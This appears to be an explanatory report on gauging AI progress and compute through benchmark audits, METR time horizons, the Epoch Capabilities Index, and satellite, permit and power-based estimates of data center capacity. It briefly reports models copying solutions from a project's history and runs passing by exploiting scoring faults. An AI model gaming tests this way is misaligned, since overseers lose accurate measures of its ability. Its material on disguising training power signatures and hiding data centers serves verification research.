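Thorough audits take a lot of work. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified needed at least 828 individual assessments to cover about a quarter of one benchmark. Even careful checking in advance leaves errors. According to Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Terminal-Bench 2's tasks had averaged three hours of human review each, and the benchmark's maintainers later proposed fixes to 22 of them.

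The tasks auditors choose to examine also affect which errors they find. OpenAI started from tasks that its model often failed, which helps find checks that reject correct work but tends to miss checks that accept bad work, because a model passes those. Fixing only the checks that reject correct work pushes scores up.

Fixing or replacing one test can change which AI system ranks first. In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from a project's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on that test and between 64 and 84 on the others. After Artificial Analysis replaced the test, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's agent running Claude Opus 4.8,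 which scored 73.

### Questions nobody could answer yet

The surest way to keep an answer out of the training data is to ask a question that nobody has answered yet, as forecasting contests do. Entrants give probabilities for future events, so no sponsor can hold the answers in advance, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

A contest with many entrants also has the best-of-many problem, because the winner is likely to be lucky as well as good. A comparison between teams is less exposed to one entrant's luck. Suppose the organizers score each team on a question by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened and multiplying by 100. If a team of professional forecasters leads a team of AI systems by 20 points per question, that is like the forecasters giving 61% to something that happens when the AI systems gave it 50%. A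 lead of 2 points is like giving it 51%, and it would take a great many questions to tell such a lead from chance.

Forecasting tests are slow because the events have to happen before anyone can score the predictions, and by then labs have often released newer models. Testing a new model on past events is quicker, but the outcomes may be in its training data. An entry is also usually a system that combines news searches with several models, so a good result doesn't show which part was responsible.

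Open mathematical problems offer similar protection. If nobody had a proof when the model was trained, the model can't have memorized one. When the proof is in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step, and anyone can run it without trusting the lab. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant. A valid proof also doesn't show how much of it originated with the model.

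Labs can still choose which attempts to announce. If a lab tries its model on 200 open problems with a 1% chance of success on each, it has an 87% chance of solving at least one. The proof would be a real achievement, but the public wouldn't hear about the 199 or so failures or how much computing the whole effort used. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem or what it would cost.

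A fixed set of problems makes the failures visible. First Proof gives AI systems research-level mathematics problems and pays experts to grade every answer. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), in Scientific American, reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right in the second round, in June 2026. The total is uncertain because some answers were on the borderline of what a journal would accept with minor revisions. The grading took experts two days at Harvard. Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate. The article also notes that the models were particularly good at finding obscure references, so a problem that looks new may have part of its answer in an old paper.

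The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that a few of the solutions were correct and novel, while others were correct but strange or clunky. A proof checker would pass both kinds, but the difference matters in ordinary work because a colleague has to read the result and build on it. Most office tasks also have no formal statement to check and no date when the right answer becomes known, so someone who understands the job still has to judge the work.

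## From test scores to a rate of progress

Benchmark scores are hard to turn into a rate of progress. If one model raises the best score on an easy test from 80% to 90%, and its successor raises the best score on a hard test from 10% to 30%, nobody can tell from those figures which was the bigger step. Most tests also stop being useful within a year or two, once the best models get nearly everything right. Estimating a rate of progress therefore requires a scale that outlasts individual tests. METR builds one by converting results into hours of human work. Epoch AI instead puts models and benchmarks on a shared scale that has no everyday unit.

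### Converting test runs into hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works unattended for two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The first step is to time people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three engineers finish in 32, 64 and 128 minutes and a fourth gives up, the length is the cube root of 32 × 64 × 128, or 64 minutes. These people are new to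 the task and slower than someone who already knows the code, so METR suggests reading "two hours" as two hours for a new hire or freelancer.

METR then runs the model six times on each task. Software and human reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and METR rescores those where necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, METR assumes that

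ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α is higher for a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls off each time the task length doubles. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *q*:

*t* = 2^((α − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)))/β)

Here are invented results for a model called Rowan, with ten tasks at each length and six runs per task:

| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Success rate |
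|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 55 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 46 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 30 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 14 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes | 5 | 8% |

The best fit has α of about 3.6 and β of about 0.6. At 50% the logarithm in the formula is zero, so the horizon is 2^(3.6/0.6), or 64 minutes. At 80% the logarithm is 1.39, and the horizon is 13 minutes. If Rowan's successor is released a year later with a 50% horizon of 512 minutes, the horizon has doubled three times, which is a doubling time of four months. With many models, METR gets the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date.

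A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 80% figure is also less independent of the 50% figure than it looks. METR (2026) points out that both come from the same two-parameter curve, so a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The improvement flattens the whole curve, which lowers the fitted success rate on short tasks even though the model does just as well on them as before.

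### The tasks ran out before the models did

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to different testing software. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 131 days with the new tasks, compared with 165 with the old. Estimated horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The agreement between the two sets is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that they share 155 tasks and so are not independent replications.

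The larger set still had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

Having so few tasks also makes the measure easier to distort. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which the best models moved through during 2025. Many of the tasks that may be among those 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises on publicly known topics. A lab that trained on similar tasks could lengthen its model's horizon without improving much else, and might do so by accident, because it wants to sell those skills anyway.

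The post also argues, less convincingly, that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from the logistic curve. A METR employee replied in the comments with a different curve that still gave an exponential trend. The employee thinks the trend appears because task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' raw scores rise at a steady rate, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks. The reply does confirm that converting scores to hours strongly affects how fast progress appears. In the Rowan example, raising the average success rate from 50% to 59% would be enough to double the horizon, so the same improvement looks much larger when reported in hours.

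In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When hardly any are left, the estimate depends largely on a few long tasks and the details of the fitting. METR (2026) had already seen this when it corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme fits. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

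METR added longer tasks to address this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on November 20. According to a report in The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly tenfold in a year.

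The doubling times of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months don't establish that progress keeps speeding up, because they cover different periods and tasks. For models released since the start of 2024, the previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, which is shorter than the new figure. There is fairly good evidence that horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than before, but the headline doubling times can't show whether growth sped up again during 2026.

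METR also added tasks that need judgment and have no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models still improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier to what METR calls "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Presumably a design can meet a grading standard without being one that a researcher would choose to run. METR has no comparable doubling time for this kind of work, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

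### The rate is firmer than the level

METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the trend without that assumption. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a task that some engineers fail is harder than the successful engineers' times suggest.

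The rate stays the same if every human time is off by the same factor, because the error cancels out. If METR's human times were all 2.3 times too long, Rowan's horizon would really be 28 minutes and its successor's 223. Both original estimates would be badly wrong, but the horizon would still have doubled three times in a year.

An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. If the engineers who timed the 512-minute tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the 64-minute ones, the slower engineers would have needed 1,024 minutes for the longer tasks. Rowan's successor would then be four doublings ahead instead of three, and the doubling time would be three months instead of four. METR could help by releasing data on who attempted which tasks.

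Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for an AI. They reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models with a spline, a flexible curve whose shape comes from the data, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

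Their method predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method did, on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the gain came from improved estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes the recent trend. But if there is another flat stretch among tasks that take people several weeks, a small gain in ability could make a future model's horizon jump, and METR's straight-line method would not show why.

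Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs add less information than they appear to. If runs were independent, METR's curve implies that a model would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. Running a model six more times on the same task is therefore a poor substitute for adding another task, but long tasks are more expensive to make.

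None of this justifies long extrapolations. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models that matched METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from one week to ten weeks in a year, but that assumes growth stays exponential, and the past data also fit other curves.

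### Linking models that never took the same test

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gave each model an ability score that was not converted to human time. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. This suggests that much of what METR's chart tracks is general ability on its tasks, expressed in hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not express ability in hours, so it can include benchmarks that nobody has timed people on.

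Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can answer one needs only a little more capability to answer most of them. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope.

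In an invented example of how the linking works, an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 2, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

- Ash took only the easy test and scored 50%, so its capability is 0.
- Beech scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it at 1, because σ(2) is 0.88. It scored 12% on the hard test, so that test must be one unit above Beech, at 2.
- Cedar took only the hard test and scored 50%, so its capability is 2.

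Ash and Cedar have no test in common, but the method places Cedar two units ahead. It also makes checkable predictions, such as a score of about 98% for Cedar on the easy test.

These estimates depend on Beech's score on the hard test. If its true score were 18%, the test's difficulty would fall to about 1.8, and Cedar's capability would fall with it. Contamination could have the same effect, because if Beech had seen some of the test's answers, its inflated score would make the test look easier than it is and Cedar look weaker. Having many overlapping models protects against this, so Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, a little under a fifth of the possible combinations. In practice the slopes are unknown too, and a computer estimates all the quantities together by finding the values that best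 reproduce the scores.

Some of those scores came from Epoch's own tests, run under consistent conditions. Others came from outside collections, where the scaffold or prompt may have varied, and any errors in those scores carry over into the index. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the scale, paid for the research, and two of the five authors work there. Epoch published the code, so others can rerun the fit or leave out benchmarks they distrust.

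On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65. As of late 2025, the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That yearly gain is about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The public version, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, uses the same approach with newer data and different units, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with these.

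The index has risen roughly linearly while time horizons have risen exponentially. These trends are consistent because the index behaves like the logarithm of the horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula connecting the two, which converts a rise of 0.55 units a year into a horizon that doubles about every four months. That is close to METR's own estimate, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since they used METR's horizons to fit the formula. The conversion also may not hold for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons derived from the index are more than 30 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' tasks.

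### Detecting an acceleration

People who worry about AI speeding up its own development would like an early warning from public scores. To test whether their method could provide one, Ho and colleagues simulated years of models and benchmarks in which capability growth suddenly sped up at a date they chose. They gave the method only the resulting scores. It fitted two straight lines with a break between them and detected an acceleration if the second was steep enough compared with the first.

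The method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, which matters because a breakthrough may start at a single lab.

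The method's weak point is false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If there were a 10% chance that a real doubling had begun, and the method never missed one, then out of 1,000 such situations it would raise 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones. Only about 23% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag cases that deserve a closer look.

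When applied to real scores, the method placed a break in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 units a year before the break to 0.689 after it, a factor of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold. Two other pieces of evidence support the break. METR's data show a possible change at about the same time, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four, and the first reasoning models came out a few months later.

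The two to three months also start only when public models begin improving faster. If a lab made a breakthrough and kept the resulting models to itself for six months, the breakthrough would not affect public scores until the lab released them. A lab that held back several improvements and released them together could also produce a jump whose timing has little to do with when the progress happened. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 used an internal version of the index.

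### What one number leaves out

A single scale works well for measuring large gaps between models. GPT-5 is far above GPT-4 on any reasonable choice of benchmarks. Averaging over many tests also gives a steadier estimate of the rate of progress than following one test until it saturates.

The choice of benchmarks can easily reorder models whose scores are close. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at the usual rate. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count almost twice without adding any new information. Models also have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its place on the scale predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. In an earlier analysis, Epoch found a second pattern in the scores after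 general capability, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and called it "Claudiness".

Two models tied on the scale can also differ at work that benchmarks don't cover. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are far from covering the full range of economically useful tasks. Suppose two models are both at 2.6 on the scale, and a company's staff grade ten market reports written by each. One model could average 80% and the other 60%, and both would still be at 2.6 because the reports don't count toward the scale.

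There is reason to expect such differences in work that software can't check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where automatic checks are possible. Newsroom America explains that the method suits other work less well, because nobody can quickly tell whether a choice such as what to research next was a good one. Benchmarks are also easiest to build where software can mark the answers, so a model may rise on the scale faster than it improves at the rest of a job.

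Grading by hand could reveal the difference, but someone who knows the job would have to read every answer, which would be slow for the 179 models in Ho and colleagues' data.

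## Data centers and their power use, seen from outside

Outsiders can estimate a lab's computing power, which benchmark scores don't show, by looking at its data centers. The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city and give off so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate a data center's computing capacity from photographs and planning documents. Anyone with the same photographs can repeat most of the steps.

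### Finding a site

Epoch's researchers usually start looking for data centers in company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. They first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times, then read that some were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and recognized the design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as new Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

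From above, a data center can look like a warehouse, so Epoch looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators lined up beside the building, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten meters across, which is enough to show when land was cleared or a roof was completed. Counting fans requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Recent images that sharp cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

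Satellite images are especially good for checking construction schedules. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, said that its new 100 MW site in Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with a satellite image from April 3, which showed that the foundations were still unfinished. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures," but its April announcement also gave a new date for finishing the first phase, December 2026.

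Permits provide some information that images can't. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute, and the permit documents list the number and size of the planned generators. Operators often size the generators to carry the site's full load, so their total capacity gives an estimate of peak power. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than their full load requires.

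Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system limits how much computing a building can do. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates IT power, the electricity that the site's computers can draw:

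IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The formula includes an overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. A second formula gives the power capacity of the whole site, including the cooling itself:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

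Epoch checked the cooling model against a permit for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute equal one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so the permit's figure equals 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, within 1% of the estimate. This confirms the cooling capacity but doesn't test the later steps, which estimate computing capacity from cooling capacity.

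To get from power to chips, Epoch uses:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers equipment outside those servers. When Epoch has no better figure, it uses 1.74 for the two combined, based on one of Nvidia's systems. If a company has disclosed its chip count, Epoch calculates IT power from that count instead, which is more reliable than estimating it from the fans.

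A hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each would hold about 57,000 chips, because each chip needs 1,740 watts once overheads are included. If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true number is between about 41,000 and 80,000.

The last step allows for some chips being faster than others:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

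The number in brackets is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. If each chip at the hypothetical site is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site has roughly 140,000 H100-equivalents.

The fans don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch often has to infer the type from when the building opened and which chips its owner was buying at the time, using separate estimates of chip sales. A wrong guess about the chip type can matter more than a wrong power estimate. If the chips at the invented site were an older model that was half as fast for the same power, the site would have only about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

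### How large the errors are

The method has worked best at Stargate Abilene. Epoch has six estimates of each building's total power capacity, some from direct reports and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates may not all be independent, because Crusoe, the site's developer, published both a power capacity and a chip count in the same 2024 report.

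Epoch's model first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch later learned that it had applied its formula for evaporative cooling towers to air-cooled condensers. The size of the error made it easy to notice, but a similar mistake that made the figure only 30% too high might have gone unnoticed and still be in the database.

Epoch's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two, because the same cooling unit can run at different settings. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch had partly tuned the model to those figures, so the comparison somewhat overstates how accurate it would be on a new site.

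Errors of this size matter less for tracking growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a factor of 1.4 is about five months of growth. As with METR's time horizons, an error that changes every measurement by the same factor, such as a wrong estimate of overhead, doesn't change the doubling time. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more computation with the same power.

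Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of world capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales.

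Much of the database's growth therefore came from Epoch adding sites to it, so its total is a poor guide to how fast the world's capacity is growing. The database also favors large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, so older, smaller and foreign sites are more likely to be in the missing half.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Chinese data centers are harder to study from outside because there are usually fewer documents to work with. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China.

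The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one roof has just three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that those two buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones appear complete and have dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes satellites as unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. The density of the cooling helped make that distinction at Horinger, but Cottier and Bye also had Huawei documents describing servers designed for training and running large models.

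The images also show signs that three of the four buildings were operating. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts", which a turning fan produces because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Cottier and Bye expected the fourth building to start up by December 2026.

Those three buildings may not be full, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding district. That leaves 170 MW in operation, though the district average may not fit Huawei's buildings.

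Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger campus is running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B chips. They rate a 910C at about three-quarters of an Nvidia H100, and Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5 H100s. They put the campus's total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The main conclusion holds despite that much uncertainty. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that holds the current record, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. This compares single sites, though, and a country could have many medium-sized data centers without having a record-breaking one.

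### Utility records, turbine permits and heat

Electricity suppliers and regulators keep records that can confirm or contradict estimates based on cooling equipment. One example is Colossus 1 in Memphis, an older data center built by xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In July 2024 the city's utility published a satellite image marked with a substation supplying 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists found a third substation in a later image, about the same size as the planned one, and inferred that it would supply another 150 MW. The utility had said in May 2025 that xAI had asked for an additional 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, so the utility's figure was much more precise.

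A utility's records cover only the power it supplies, and many new data centers plan to generate their own. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas generation of this kind. Outsiders can look for the air permits that gas turbines require, but this works only if the company has applied for them.

In Memphis, residents noticed gas turbines at Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024. The timeline in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* records what happened next. In August the center, a nonprofit legal group, asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs taken on April 9 showed 35 turbines, and days later the mayor said only 15 were running.

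On April 24 the center reported that it had flown over again with a thermal camera and found more than 30 turbines operating. Gas Outlook, an energy news site, reports that 33 of 35 were emitting heat. A count based on the paperwork would have been zero in August 2024 and 15 the following spring.

The center opposed the project and has since helped to sue xAI, so it had a reason to want a high number. But others can check its count by counting the hot exhausts in the thermal images. The images don't show how many turbines were running on the day the mayor spoke, or how many megawatts each one was producing. They are still strong evidence against the official account that fewer than half as many turbines were running.

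After the center gave notice of a lawsuit in June 2025, xAI removed the turbines it had no permit for, and the county approved the other 15. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines. Thermal imaging worked again in January 2026, when Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* used a drone to film unpermitted turbines running at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi.

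Thermal checks of data centers may soon be possible without an aircraft. In March 2026, the satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which takes thermal images as sharp as 3.5 meters per pixel. The Federation of American Scientists expects that resolution to be enough to show useful heat patterns on buildings and equipment.

### Capacity is not consumption

The cooling formulas estimate the most power a site can use. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of that capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The 99 sites in its database can draw up to 20.4 GW in total, so their average consumption is probably between 12 and 16 GW. A lab that raised its average from 60% to 80% could do about a third more computing without any visible change to its buildings. Satellite images can show that a site is on because its fans are moving, but they can't show how fast the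 fans are turning.

Power readings over time could show whether a site is training models or serving customers. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as drawing nearly constant power from hour to hour for days or months, with occasional drops to 20–25% of full power within seconds. The power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand. Hourly readings might therefore be enough to distinguish a site that only trains models from one that only serves customers, but many sites could do both.

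More frequent power readings might make it possible to detect training directly. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Customers' requests arrive at irregular times and don't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings per second, and with only one it caught about a third of the runs.

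A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms by combining results from many periods before raising an alarm. An operator could try to disguise the rhythm, but the most effective disguise they tested still failed within a day in 87% of runs. In small-scale training, that disguise also needed almost twice as much computing to get the same result.

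All the detection results come from simulated power readings. The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of customer use themselves and haven't checked it against a real data center. Other regular loads could also trigger the detector, including large batches of requests that a lab runs offline. Somebody also has to install the meter on the site's power supply, so the method is more useful to treaty inspectors than to journalists or researchers with no right of entry.

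### Tenants and small sites

A photograph of a data center doesn't show who is using its chips. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, and such a change of tenant may not be visible from above. Labs often rent space from cloud companies under secret terms, and sometimes they rent only part of a building. Better Data Center Project tried to locate the 15 GW of computing that Anthropic had reportedly contracted by October 2026 and could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 GW to particular sites. Even a complete map of data centers wouldn't show how much computing each lab has or how it divides its chips between training, research and customers.

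The cooling model also doesn't work for some large buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get packed more densely.

Small data centers are hard even to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold rests on a single study, in which an automated classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

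A hundred sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each would together have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Leaving out sites this small makes little difference to a comparison of the largest sites, but enough of them could add noticeably to the world total.

### What it would cost to hide a data center

An ordinary data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $2.6 billion at Epoch's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, assuming it used 40,000 chips like Nvidia's B200. Hiding it would cost more, because the owner would also have to conceal about 70 MW of heat and find a power supply that didn't attract attention. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a training site of this size could work underwater, but only under demanding conditions. The main obstacle is maintenance, since large training runs currently need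 a lot of hands-on repair. A data center in a mine would be much easier to maintain, and its owner could pass off the construction as ordinary mining.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot be ruled out. Satellites are also of limited help once such a site exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests following up suspicious images with inspections and information from data center equipment suppliers, but acknowledges that a well-hidden site with tight security could still escape notice.

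Faking capacity would be expensive. Epoch attributes $12 billion of the cost per gigawatt to land, buildings and utility works, so a complete 100 MW site without any chips would cost about $1.2 billion. Installing extra cooling units on an existing roof would be far cheaper and might fool an observer who had only one photograph. To fool an observer who also checked for vapor, moving fans and heat over several months, the owner would have to keep the equipment running. Even then, the utility's records would show too little electricity use.

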